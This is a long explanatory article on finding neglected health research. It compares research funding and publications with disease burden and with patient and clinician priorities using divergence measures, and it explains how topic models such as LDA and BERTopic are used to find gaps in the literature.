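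Recalculating the relationship from the tables published by Ballreich and colleagues shows where the difference comes from. The first and last rows below are the published results, and the rows between them are the recalculations. $R^2$ is the share of variation explained.

| How burden and 2019 funding are compared | Diseases | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logged, with HIV (Ballreich and colleagues) | 46 | 0.29 |
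| Unlogged, with HIV | 46 | 0.12 |
| Unlogged, without HIV | 45 | 0.24 |
| Unlogged, without HIV, only conditions on the 1999 list | 26 | 0.21 |
| The same, with heart disease at its 2006 funding | 26 | 0.03 |
| Unlogged, without HIV (Carter and Gevorkian) | 26 | 0.05 |

Carter and Gevorkian compared percentages without taking logarithms, which cuts $R^2$ by more than half. A few extreme diseases dominate such a comparison. The most extreme is HIV, which accounted for 0.4 percent of American DALYs in 2019 and 7.7 percent of the NIH budget. Removing HIV doubles $R^2$, so its removal cannot explain why Carter and Gevorkian's $R^2$ is so low. When they included HIV, nearly all their values were below 0.02.

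The choice of diseases matters less than how analysts match each disease to a line in the NIH accounts. Gillum and colleagues recorded $398 million for ischaemic heart disease in 2006, while Ballreich and colleagues recorded $1.6 billion for 2008 (in 2019 dollars) and $1.4 billion for 2019. The NIH changed its accounting system between 2006 and 2008, and the later figures may also cover heart disease more broadly. Heart disease has the largest burden, so using the $398 million figure instead removes nearly the whole relationship between funding and burden. Carter and Gevorkian accepted only exact matches between narrow categories, and their figure may be closer to $398 million.

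A single political decision can also change $R^2$. Annual NIH spending on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias rose from about $0.5 billion in 2008 to $2.4 billion in 2019, after Congress set out to increase it. Carter and Gevorkian traced the recent weakening of the correlation to this change. Like $D$, $R^2$ describes the whole portfolio and can hide a single neglected disease. COPD, for example, accounted for 4.5 percent of DALYs but got only 0.3 percent of the NIH budget in 2019.

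### Divergence and the disease that nobody studies

A correlation doesn't show how much research is in the wrong place. For this, analysts can treat burden and research as two distributions over diseases and measure the divergence between them. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, using the first distribution $p$ as the weights. It is zero when the distributions match and grows as they separate. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result.

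Suppose three diseases have burden shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and research shares of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Nobody studies the first disease, although it causes half the burden. If research comes first in the formula, the divergence is

$$0 + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} = 0.69.$$

If research comes first in the divergence, the unstudied disease contributes nothing directly because its weight is zero. It affects the result only through the excess research on the other two diseases. If burden comes first, the unstudied disease contributes $0.5 \ln(0.5/0)$, which makes the divergence infinite.

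For detecting undone science, burden should probably come first in the divergence, because an unstudied disease then makes the score infinite and is impossible to overlook. But an infinite score cannot track progress, and a portfolio would get the same score for ignoring a disease with a thousandth of the burden. A common remedy is smoothing, which adds a small amount to every share so that none is zero. The score then depends heavily on the amount added. If the first disease had 1 percent of the research and the other two kept their 3:2 ratio, the divergence would be 1.61, and with 0.1 percent it would be 2.76. The simpler measure $D$, the fraction of research that would have to move, is 0.5 for the original example, whichever distribution comes first.

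*Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) puts burden first in its divergence measure, so a disease with no research would make the measure infinite. This did not happen, because the main analysis sorts diseases into 16 broad categories that all have many papers. Heart attacks, for example, fall under ischaemic heart disease, which is part of cardiovascular disease. The broad categories keep the measure finite, but they can also hide an unstudied disease within a well-studied category. The trend was similar with finer categories, with smoothing and with three other measures of divergence.

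### Has research followed the burden?

Schmallenbach and colleagues measured the supply of research by papers published between 1999 and 2021. To link these papers to diseases, they had a language model judge about a million pairs, each consisting of a PubMed subject heading and a cause of ill health. Two cardiologists separately matched the headings for cardiovascular disease. Against their labels, the model classified 94.9 percent of articles correctly, compared with 67.0 percent for the older method, which uses hospital diagnosis codes. The 8.6 million publications reported in the abstract are links between an article and a disease, and they come from 6.7 million articles.

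The divergence fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 because the burden of infectious diseases, and of conditions such as malnutrition and complications of childbirth, fell towards the small share of research they already had. Research shares barely moved. To find the cause, Schmallenbach and colleagues held each distribution constant in turn. When they fixed the research shares at their 1999 values and let only the burden change, the resulting curve was almost identical to the real one. The divergence did not fall at all when they fixed the burden and let only the research change. Comparing each year's burden with research ten years later made no difference.

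The test can't show what caused the burden to fall. Some of the decline may be due to cures from earlier research, in which case research narrowed the gap even though research shares stayed the same. This is a general problem with using burden as a yardstick, because successful research shrinks the burden of a disease and makes it look overfunded. Carter and Gevorkian suggest that something like this happened with breast cancer.

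Schmallenbach and colleagues expect the divergence to grow again, because research lags behind the burden of diseases that are now growing, such as heart disease. Their abstract gives an increase of a third over the next two decades, while the text gives about 50 percent, from 0.18 in 2021 to 0.27 in 2050. These figures are compatible if the growth is fairly even, since the divergence would then rise by about a third in the first twenty years. But 2021 is an unusual base year. Respiratory infections caused 16 percent of the world's DALYs that year, up from 8 percent in 2019, and the surge in COVID-19 research had brought the divergence to an exceptional low. Measured from 2019, when the reported percentages imply it was about 0.22, the projected rise is only about a fifth.

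Zhou, Garg and Fetzer (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in the preprint *Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks*. Using data on 204 countries and territories and 15 disease groups from 1990 to 2021, they found that the responsiveness of research to domestic burden more than doubled. They also found that outbreaks lead to quick and lasting increases in research, an effect that was much stronger in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

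The two results can both be true. *(How) Do Health Shocks Reallocate Research Direction?*, an earlier paper by Zhou, Garg and Fetzer on the same question, estimates how the number of papers changes with burden within each country and disease. Schmallenbach and colleagues compared shares worldwide. Suppose a country publishes 10 of the world's 1,000 papers and moves 5 of them to malaria when malaria gets worse. Its own research has responded strongly, but malaria's share of the world total has risen by only half a percentage point. Schmallenbach and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, since sub-Saharan Africa was the only region to put a larger share of its research into the diseases that burden it most. Responsiveness may also have doubled and still be low. The preprint reports that maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions and many infectious diseases remain understudied. It also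 reports that without philanthropy-funded research, the estimated growth in responsiveness in lower-income countries would have been nearly 40 percent smaller.

Analysts can also check the funding studies by counting papers. Leiden Madtrics' *Why are global health needs unmet by research efforts?* describes an analysis of publications that found relatively little research on stroke and depression, even in richer countries. Depression therefore gets relatively little research whether analysts count NIH dollars or papers.

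### Should research be proportional to burden?

All these comparisons assume that research should follow burden, at least roughly. The main objection is that a funder should consider how much good the next grant will do, which depends on the science as well as the size of the problem. *The Allocation of Publicly-Funded Biomedical Research* makes the economic case that spending should depend on the relative costs and benefits of different kinds of research, and that burden is only a sign of the benefits. The NIH's director, Harold Varmus, told Congress in 1999 that public health need was one of five criteria, alongside scientific quality, scientific opportunity, a diverse portfolio and the upkeep of laboratories and training. He also pointed out that much basic research belongs to no single disease. Treatments for AIDS, for example, grew out of cancer research on viruses in chickens and mice.

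A little algebra shows what proportionality takes for granted. Suppose that disease $i$ has burden $D_i$ and already gets $x_i$ dollars, and that one more dollar averts

$$\frac{t_i D_i}{x_i^{\eta}}$$

Suppose that an extra dollar of research on disease $i$ averts $t_i D_i x_i^{-\eta}$ DALYs, where $x_i$ is the disease's current funding, $D_i$ is its burden, $t_i$ is how tractable it is, and $\eta$ is how quickly returns diminish. A funder who wants to avert as many DALYs as possible should allocate money so that an extra dollar would avert the same number for every disease, which happens when $x_i$ is proportional to $(t_i D_i)^{1/\eta}$. If all diseases are equally tractable and $\eta = 1$, funding should be proportional to burden. If $\eta = 2$, it should be proportional to the square root of burden, so a disease with twice the burden should get 1.41 times the money. This is close to the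 1.37 that Gillum and colleagues found. The NIH's pattern could therefore mean that it neglects high-burden diseases, or that it responds sensibly to quickly diminishing returns. None of the regressions estimates $\eta$ or $t_i$, so we cannot use them to decide between these explanations.

Millum (2022), in *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?*, gives the most careful defence of using burden. He grants that opportunity varies, but sees no reason to think it varies systematically with how common or severe a disease is, or with how much funding it has received. Differences in opportunity would then put individual diseases above or below the line of proportional funding without changing its slope. This supports burden as a default for a whole portfolio, but gives much less support to a claim about any one disease, because researchers may have no good ideas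 for studying that disease.

Another reply is based on past funding. Ballreich and colleagues found that a disease's funding in 2008 explained 88 percent of the variation in 2019, and that burden added nothing significant once they included past funding. They doubt that the most promising diseases would stay the same for so long. The 88 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because burden was also fairly stable, so a funder that followed it perfectly would have had a stable budget too. The correlation of only 0.08 between changes in burden and changes in funding is better evidence. Still, funding moved in the same direction as burden in some cases where burden changed a lot. The share of DALYs due to drug use disorders rose by 58 percent and their funding by 25 percent, while HIV's share fell by 40 percent and its funding by 19 percent.

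Opportunity also depends partly on earlier funding, which is probably the most important reply for undone science. A disease that few people have been paid to study will have few experts, laboratory tools and strong proposals, so a funder who looks only at proposals will see little opportunity. Varmus described remedies, such as advertising money for a neglected topic and inviting scientists from neighbouring fields to workshops. COVID-19 showed how fast researchers can change topics when funders want them to. Respiratory infections rose from 3 percent of disease research in 2019 to between 12 and 14 percent in the next two years, although few other diseases are likely to get that much money and attention.

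Millum also argues that funding should not be strictly proportional to burden. He imagines 75 patients who each lose 40 DALYs to disease A and 25 who each lose 20 to disease B. A funder has $12 million, and each million spent on a disease saves every patient who has it one DALY. Proportional funding would give A about $10.3 million and B about $1.7 million, leaving a total loss of about 2,685 DALYs. Giving everything to A would leave 2,600 and do more for the patients who are worst off. Millum concludes that funders should give extra weight to severe diseases. In some rich countries low back pain and lung cancer cause a similar number of DALYs, but the burden of back pain is spread over far more people, so on this view lung cancer should get more money. The weight analysts give to severity could reverse some findings of underfunding, particularly for common, mild conditions.

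The comparison also depends on whose burden is counted and for what year. Tuberculosis causes 0.08 percent of DALYs in high-income countries and 3.4 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, so American spending on it can look too high if only Americans are counted and too low if foreigners are included. Research also takes years to help anyone, which is a reason to use future burden. Millum cites a projection that dementia will rise from 3.5 percent of the world's deaths in 2016 to 7.1 percent in 2060. Carter and Gevorkian saw the increase in Alzheimer's funding as a move away from need, but on this projection it could be good planning. For the portfolio as a whole, however, the fit with funding was no better when Gillum and colleagues used projected burden for 2015 and 2030.

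A gap in one funder's portfolio is evidence of undone science only if no other funder fills it. In 2018 the British government spent 13.2 percent of its disease-specific research money on cancer, which caused 19.7 percent of the country's DALYs, so cancer looked neglected. Millum calculates that cancer's share was about 26 percent with charities included, which made it look favoured.

Park, Woolhiser and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases*, divided each skin disease's share of funding by its share of burden. Psoriasis had the worst ratio, with 12.1 percent of the skin disease burden and 0.09 percent of the NIH's skin disease funding. They note that drug companies have invested heavily in psoriasis, but the funding figure is also hard to believe. The NIH's own accounts put psoriasis research at $16 million in 2019. If this were 0.09 percent of its spending on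 skin disease, the total would be about $18 billion a year, nearly half the agency's budget. The search for grants probably missed most of the psoriasis research. Leprosy had funding but, to the precision of the data, no American burden, so calculating its ratio would have required dividing by zero.

Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, raises a problem that better data on diseases would not solve. Under the fair-share principle, which comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, each disease should get research in proportion to its share of all suffering from disease, tractability aside. Wang objects that burden estimates attribute this suffering to its immediate causes. Poverty or bad housing may contribute a good deal to someone's heart disease, but the DALYs are counted under heart disease, and a funder who divides the budget by disease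 will tend to pay for biomedical work on the heart. Research on how urban green space affects health, one of Wang's examples, might reduce the burden of many diseases at once. But it has no row in a table of diseases, so comparing that table with a list of grants would not reveal that it was missing.

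## Comparing research with what patients, clinicians and the public ask for

Analysts can also compare research portfolios with what patients and clinicians ask for, which can include topics that a table of diseases doesn't list. These requests are direct evidence that people who don't set the research agenda think a question is worth studying. That is part of the definition of undone science, and disease burden figures cannot show it.

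In the best-known early comparison of this kind, *Relation between agendas of the research community*, Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000) searched for published and unpublished studies of treatments for osteoarthritis of the knee. Of these studies, 59 percent were about drugs and 26 percent about surgery. Tallon and colleagues then asked people who might use the research what they wanted studied. Of 67 survey respondents, 36 percent put knee replacement first and 21 percent chose education and advice.

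The most popular answer was therefore a form of surgery, and surgery already accounted for a quarter of the studies. Education has a clearer shortfall. *Consumer involvement in research is essential*, a letter the same researchers published four months earlier, reported that education accounted for 6.5 percent of the 930 studies they had found. Physiotherapy accounted for only 3.5 percent, although 63 percent of the patients who answered that question had tried it. Having tried it doesn't mean they wanted more research on it, however. *Epidemiology of research into interventions for the treatment of osteoarthritis*, which gives the literature count in more detail, also found that research had followed changes in consumer demand over time, though with significant gaps.

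### From a survey to a top ten

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004 partly in response to the osteoarthritis study, made this kind of survey a standard procedure. It organises "priority setting partnerships" of patients, carers and clinicians, each usually covering one condition or type of care. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, it has facilitated more than 200 of them.

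A partnership begins with a steering group that, according to the James Lind Alliance, represents patients, carers and clinicians equally. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) describe the next steps in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*. The group sends out a survey asking which questions about the condition people would like research to answer. An information specialist, advised by patients and clinicians, usually merges similar questions. The partnership then searches the literature and removes any questions that research has already answered. In a second survey, people vote on the remaining questions, which cuts the list to 30 at most. Finally, patients, carers and clinicians meet at a workshop, rank the questions in small groups over up to three rounds, and agree on a top ten.

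The literature search relies on systematic reviews, which combine the results of existing studies. A question stays on the list if no reliable review from the past three years covers it, or if a review covers it but leaves it open. A review leaves a question open when its confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, includes zero effect. For example, if the interval runs from a 40 percent cut in relapses to a 10 percent increase, the treatment's effect is still uncertain. If it runs from a 10 percent cut to a 40 percent cut, the question is settled, provided that a clinician agrees the difference matters to patients. Under this rule, a question would still count as uncertain even if large trials had shown that the effect lay between a 1 percent cut and a 1 percent increase, which for practical purposes means the treatment does nothing.

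The search separates answered questions from unanswered ones, but it does not show which unanswered questions are unstudied. A question stays on the list if nobody has investigated it, if twenty trials were inconclusive, or if several good trials exist but nobody has reviewed them recently. To find the unstudied ones, an analyst has to count the studies or grants on each question.

### Drugs and other treatments

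Crowe and colleagues compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships, completed between 2007 and 2013, with clinical trials. The partnerships covered conditions such as asthma, stroke, eczema and tinnitus, and their 149 priorities mentioned 126 treatments. The researchers took random samples of trials that had recruited patients in the United Kingdom and appeared in an international register between 2003 and 2012. They classified the treatments in 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials. The percentages below come from their December 2015 erratum, which corrects the original table.

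| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, diet, social care, other | 59% | 32% | 3% |
| Distance from priorities | – | 27 points | 68 points |

The distance in the last row is a calculation from the corrected percentages. It is the measure $D$ from the first section, which statisticians call the total variation distance. For non-commercial trials it is

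$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|37-18| + |31-23| + |32-59|\right) = 27,$$

and for commercial trials it is ½(68 + 12 + 56) = 68. In other words, 27 percent of the treatments in non-commercial trials, and 68 percent of those in commercial trials, would have to move to another category to match the priorities.

Chance alone produces some distance, because $D$ can't be negative and any two samples differ a little. With samples as small as the 126 treatments in the priorities, two groups with identical preferences would typically be about 5 points apart (treating each mention as independent), so chance is unlikely to explain the observed 27 points. Using only three categories tends to make the gap look smaller. If trials had too much surgery and too few diagnostics, the two differences would partly cancel out because both belong to the middle category.

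However, the classification exaggerates the gap in another way. When a priority named no specific treatment, as in a question about which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, Crowe and colleagues put it under "other". A drug trial might answer that question, but the question counts as demand for something other than drugs. If 20 (an invented number) of the 74 treatments in the last category came from such questions, leaving them out would reduce the gap for non-commercial trials from 27 points to 19.

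The trials were also not matched to the 14 conditions. Only one of the partnerships was about a cancer, while cancer accounts for a large share of drug trials. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between diseases rather than between what researchers and patients want for the same disease. The older osteoarthritis study avoided this problem by keeping to one condition.

Companies mostly test drugs. Crowe and colleagues point out that if only 3 percent of the treatments in commercial trials are of the kinds patients most often prioritised, few of these trials can be comparing a drug with a non-drug alternative. A patient with depression who wants to know whether a pill works better than psychological therapy will probably not find out from these trials.

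Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are easier to design and interpret, and that some questions never occur to researchers. Breathing exercises for asthma are one example. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a British collaboration on respiratory research, said that nobody would have identified them as a popular subject without the asthma partnership. A funder then paid for a randomised trial. Crowe and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of British funders. Those that mostly waited for researchers' proposals paid mainly for drug trials and for work on cancer and cardiovascular disease, while those that mostly chose topics before inviting proposals covered many more kinds of treatment and illness. This suggests that the way funders choose projects contributes to the gap.

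### Counting the studies on each priority

In *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities*, Jun, Manns and colleagues (2015) looked at individual questions instead of types of treatment. They compared research from 2010 to 2013 with a list of the top ten research priorities for people on or near kidney dialysis. The list was based on a Canadian survey of 173 patients, 107 health professionals and 37 carers, and a workshop of 34 people. Of 1,116 papers in leading journals, 17.4 percent addressed one of the ten priorities, as did 22.5 percent of 315 registered trials and 21.4 percent of 70 funded studies.

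Four of the ten got almost no attention: itching, access to transplants, the psychological and social impact of kidney failure, and the effects of dietary restrictions. None of the 70 funded studies addressed any of them. Research on access to transplants and on psychosocial impact may have appeared in journals that Jun and colleagues did not search, but this would not explain the lack of grants.

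More recent studies have found similar gaps. *Mapping the gap* (Holliman and Saunders, 2025) compared emergency care papers from South Africa's Western Cape with 26 priorities that local stakeholders had agreed on in 2021 outside the James Lind Alliance. *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) used data on 452 studies from 30 British funders, worth almost £113 million in total.

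| Study | Research counted | Share addressing any listed priority | Priorities with little or no research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | 1,116 papers, 2010–2013 | 17% | 4 of 10 (almost none) |
| Holliman and Saunders | 246 papers, 2017–2021 | 24% | 5 of 26 (none) |
| Bish and colleagues | 452 funded studies, 2020–2025 | 100% | 5 of 23 (none) |

The third column is a poor measure of how well research matches demand, because it depends heavily on how broadly a partnership words its questions. The first childhood cancer priority is to find effective and kinder treatments, including for relapsed cancer. It covers 365 of the 452 studies, and 85 percent of those are pre-clinical work, such as research on how tumours resist drugs. Another, narrower priority is about improving children's experience of a Hickman line, a tube that stays in a vein for months. The more questions a partnership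 merges into one priority, the more likely it is that at least one study will match it.

The result also depends on how strictly analysts match studies to priorities. Jun and colleagues used a strict rule and did not count a study linking heart disease to cognitive function in dialysis patients towards the priority on heart health. With a looser rule, the 17 percent would have been higher. It is also hard to say whether 17 percent is too low, because a top ten does not show what share of research its questions should get. Jun and colleagues do not think all research should follow patients' priorities.

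The procedure may also partly explain the low percentage for dialysis. If a trial in 2011 had settled a question that mattered greatly to patients, the literature search would have removed that question from the list, and the trial would have counted as research that did not address patients' priorities. An analyst can avoid this by counting only research done after the partnership has chosen its questions. Bish and colleagues came closer to this by starting their count in 2020, when the childhood cancer partnership launched its first survey.

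Priorities with no research are better evidence of undone science than a low overall percentage. Bish and colleagues found no funding for five childhood cancer priorities: the experience of being in hospital, the move to adult services, the emotional wellbeing of staff, the long-term effects of additional medicines such as antibiotics, and Hickman lines. In the Western Cape, two of the five priorities with no research also concern staff wellbeing. Bish and colleagues may have missed some studies, because they left out grants for research infrastructure and 17 of the funders they contacted declined or did not reply. The priority on hospital experience includes better food, toys and internet access, which a hospital could provide without waiting for research.

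Funders may not notice such gaps. Before the mapping study, representatives of 16 cancer research funders met to discuss the childhood cancer priorities. What they thought they were funding largely matched what they thought they should fund. Bish and colleagues wonder whether each funder assumed that someone else was paying for the rest.

Publishing a list of research priorities can help, but funders do not necessarily follow its order. Bish and colleagues describe a 2023 update on palliative care, which found that some money had since gone to the top eleven priorities, but that the first, care outside working hours, was only ninth in direct funding. By contrast, a British and Irish network of researchers in paediatric emergency medicine has addressed most of the questions on a list its members drew up in 2015. Patients and families did not contribute to that list, and some members may have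 proposed work they already wanted to do.

A top ten also ranks questions only within its own field. According to *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care*, the field received £6.47 million in 2022, or 0.23 percent of British health research funding. That total could have been far too small even if funders had divided it exactly as patients wished.

### Whose demand counts

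The first survey reaches only the people who hear about it and choose to answer, and the partnership can then discard some of their questions. At a James Lind Alliance symposium in 2015, Rosamund Snow and Joanna Crocker raised the possibility that the process was biased against patients and carers. Their case study was the type 1 diabetes partnership, which had rejected 22 percent of the suggested questions. An auditor should keep rejected questions and record who asked them, because the partnership can reject a question before anyone counts the research on it.

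Some questions fell outside the procedure because early partnerships looked for "treatment uncertainties", which made it harder to ask about diagnosis, care or the causes of a disease. The *Report of the JLA Community Workshop* (2017) records a debate about whether this definition was still appropriate, and a year later the Alliance adopted the broader term "evidence uncertainties" in its guidebook. Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, found that 63 percent of 515 priorities published between 2016 and 2020 still concerned treatment and management. They think this may reflect the Alliance's original focus as well as what participants wanted.

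The way funders classify their grants can also hide demand. Crocker and colleagues sorted the priorities with the system British health funders use, then asked patients and carers to group them. The patients and carers pointed out themes the system did not capture well, such as quality of life and the effects of illness on families. The system also splits research on diet among six kinds of research activity, so funders who rely on it cannot easily see how much diet research they support.

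People may also ask only for what they have learned to expect. The asthma patients who wanted research on breathing exercises are an exception, but the tendency can be strong, as Sahra Gibbon's study of a breast cancer charity shows. According to Frickel and colleagues, Gibbon conducted more than 45 interviews and five focus groups with the charity's fundraisers, advocates, scientists and staff. Many of the women had become involved through fundraising and wanted to give something back. Several described their work as campaigning but had little interest in influencing the research, and they worried about "stepping on the toes of the scientists".

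According to *Public priorities for osteoporosis and fracture research*, similar beliefs may make researchers reluctant to set priorities with patients. One is that researchers are best placed to do it. A survey can miss a research gap when patients defer to researchers, but deferring can also be reasonable, since a patient may know that she cannot judge which genetic study is promising. A few of the women wanted scientific training so that researchers would take them seriously, but others feared that training more laypeople to have a say would lower the standard of the research.

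Analysts can look for demand that people express without being surveyed, for example in the questions members of parliament ask ministers, but these questions also come from people with a particular position and audience.

Asking more people does not settle which research is missing when a movement is divided. Frickel and colleagues suggest that research on environmental causes of breast cancer may be undone science to a marginal group of advocates and negative knowledge to the majority. Suppose that 90 of 100 supporters put genetic research first and 10 put pollution first. A vote could easily remove pollution from the list of priorities, and the analyst would then not count its absence from the research as a gap. If the analyst instead compared the research with the shares of first choices, as the osteoarthritis figures allow, the expected share for pollution would be 10 percent.

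Another remedy is to report each group's priorities separately. The childhood cancer partnership held a workshop for children and young people, who chose their own top five priorities. Bish and colleagues found that the question of why children get cancer and whether it could be prevented had received £16.6 million, and faster diagnosis £2.6 million. Emotional support received £367,000 and treatment closer to home £205,000, while making hospital a better experience, the children's first choice, received nothing.

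## Finding gaps in the literature with topic models and other text analysis

A few people can read 452 childhood cancer studies and match them to a list of priorities, but a subject like obesity has hundreds of thousands of papers, so analysts use software to sort them by their wording. The same software can sort other texts, such as parliamentary questions, so analysts can look for unmet demand even where there is no ranked list of priorities.

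### How a topic model works

A topic model is an algorithm that sorts a body of texts into topics from the words that occur together. The standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word frequencies. For example, a paper on school meals might be 70 percent about children and 30 percent about diet. If "school" makes up 5 percent of the words in the children topic and 1 percent of those in the diet topic, the model expects it to make up 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 percent of the paper. In general,

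$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw},$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is topic $k$'s share of text $d$ and $\phi_{kw}$ is word $w$'s share of topic $k$.

The algorithm estimates these shares from the word counts. A common method starts by assigning every word in every text to a random topic. It then reassigns the words one at a time, favouring topics that are already common in the word's text and that already contain that word often. After many passes, words that tend to appear in the same texts end up in the same topic. The output is two tables, one with the share of each topic in each text and one with the share of each word in each topic.

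The topics come without names, so the analyst labels each one after reading its most frequent words and most typical texts. The analyst also decides which texts to include, which words to ignore and how many topics there should be.

A newer approach uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, describes a widely applicable version. A language model first turns each document into an embedding. A second algorithm compresses the embeddings, because in hundreds of dimensions the nearest and farthest documents are almost equally far away. A third groups documents that lie close together and leaves isolated ones unassigned. Finally, the program labels each group with words that are unusually common in it, using the score

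$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c} \cdot \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is how many times word $t$ appears in group $c$, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ is how many times it appears across all groups, and $A$ is the average number of words per group. If groups average 10,000 words, each use of a word that appears 5,000 times overall adds 1.1 to its score, while each use of a word that appears 100 times overall adds 4.6.

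Embeddings can put a text about fizzy drinks next to one about sugar-sweetened beverages, which LDA would do only if the texts shared enough other words. But BERTopic assumes that each document has a single topic, which Grootendorst lists as a weakness. Grootendorst found that BERTopic's topics were more coherent than LDA's in three collections of news and tweets, meaning that their leading words occurred together more often. Grootendorst also notes that coherence only roughly approximates a reader's judgement. A model can produce coherent topics and still merge a small subject into a large one.

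### Comparing research with a second set of texts

A topic model, like a count of papers, leaves out subjects that nobody has written about, however many topics the analyst specifies. To identify those subjects, the analyst needs another source, usually a second set of texts that shows what research people want.

Demand also has to be measured independently of the research. Klavans and Boyack (2017), in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, used citations instead of words to sort 58 million documents into 91,726 topics, and linked them to $203 billion of grants. They measure demand for a topic by its funding, assuming that budgets reflect the demands of patients, companies and others. This is useful for predicting where money will go, but it cannot reveal undone science because it treats a lack of funding as a lack of demand.

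Cassi, Lahatte and colleagues (2017), in *Improving fitness*, compared obesity research with questions that members of the European Parliament had asked the European Commission. They searched two large databases for papers on obesity published between 2000 and 2013, then added every cluster of citation-linked papers in which at least 10 percent of the papers concerned obesity, for a total of 287,428. To represent demand, they collected the 222 questions from 2009 to early 2015 that contained a word beginning with "obes". They fitted an LDA model with 20 topics to the papers and another with 30 topics to the questions.

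Because a topic is a distribution over words, Cassi and colleagues could measure the distance between any science topic and any parliamentary topic. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would constantly have been infinite, because the 12,428 words in the science vocabulary and the 4,466 in the parliamentary one had only 2,976 in common. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

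$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite because any word in $P$ or $Q$ also has a positive share in $M$. It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or about 0.69, for distributions with no words in common. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ does not change it. Suppose a science topic is half "sugar" and half "insulin", and a parliamentary topic is half "sugar" and half "tax". In $M$, the average of the two, "sugar" has a share of 0.5 and the other two words have 0.25 each. Both Kullback–Leibler terms are then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.35, so their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is also 0.35, half the maximum.

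About half of the parliamentary material concerned causes of obesity, such as unhealthy food, dangerous substances and the conduct of the food industry. The science was mainly biology and medicine. Deregulation of the sugar market, taxes on sweets and junk food, farm subsidies, and the costs of prevention were parliamentary topics with little or no match in the science. There was also no visible science topic on dangerous substances such as bisphenol, a chemical in some food containers. Food advertising, physical activity and diseases related to obesity had some match. The science topics closest to Parliament's concerns included the social environment and children's activities, while basic biology was among the farthest.

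Cassi and colleagues conclude that the comparison would support relatively more research on the social causes of obesity and less on metabolism and treatments. They recommend using the method to inform discussions among experts and other interested people, not as a stand-alone tool.

A topic can lack a match in the science model and still have a large literature. The smallest of the 20 science topics made up 2.3 percent of the papers, equivalent to about 6,600, so a thousand papers on food taxes would probably not have formed a separate topic. Cassi and colleagues looked more closely by fitting ten topics to the 46,507 papers with the most content on social environment and children. Taxes, advertising, food labelling and transport still did not appear as separate topics, but each of the ten covered about 4,600 papers on average.

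They also averaged each topic's distance from all the topics on the other side, which can mislead because a demand is met if even one science topic matches it well. A parliamentary topic that is 0.1 from one science topic and 0.6 from the other 19 has an average distance of 0.575. A topic that is 0.55 from all 20 has a lower average, although no science topic is close to it. This may be why research on specific diseases appeared remote from Parliament's concerns, even though the parliamentary topics on diseases had matches in the science. The distance to the nearest match is a better measure for finding gaps.

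Cassi and colleagues stress that parliamentary questions capture only part of demand. Members of the European Parliament have their own political networks and probably know the Commission's policies fairly well. They also write differently from scientists, so two topics can be far apart because of vocabulary alone. The list of demands is also fragile because it is based on only 222 questions. One of the 30 topics consisted of a single question that four members had asked.

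Most of the questions are also requests for action. A member might describe a cause of obesity and then ask what the Commission will do about it. As Cassi and colleagues point out, a government can tax junk food without further research. Many questions cite a report or a scientific paper, so a member may be asking about a chemical because someone has already studied it. An analyst can therefore use an unmatched question to decide where to search the literature, but still has to do the search.

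### Small topics and missing papers

The obesity study shows how easily a topic model can overlook a small subject, which is a serious problem when an analyst is looking for small subjects. *A Query-Driven Topic Model* (Fang, He and Procter, 2021) explains why this happens in LDA. The algorithm favours topics that are already common in a text, so it tends to assign rare words to the large topics that appear alongside them. If a collection of posts about health contains few words about food, for example, LDA may find no food topic at all. BERTopic has a similar weakness, because when an analyst asks for fewer topics, it repeatedly merges the least common topic into the one most similar to it.

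Preparing the text can remove a small subject even earlier. Cassi and colleagues dropped words that occurred in fewer than 100 papers, a normal step that makes the calculation manageable. The name of a substance that appeared in only 80 of the 287,428 papers would therefore be removed before the model ran.

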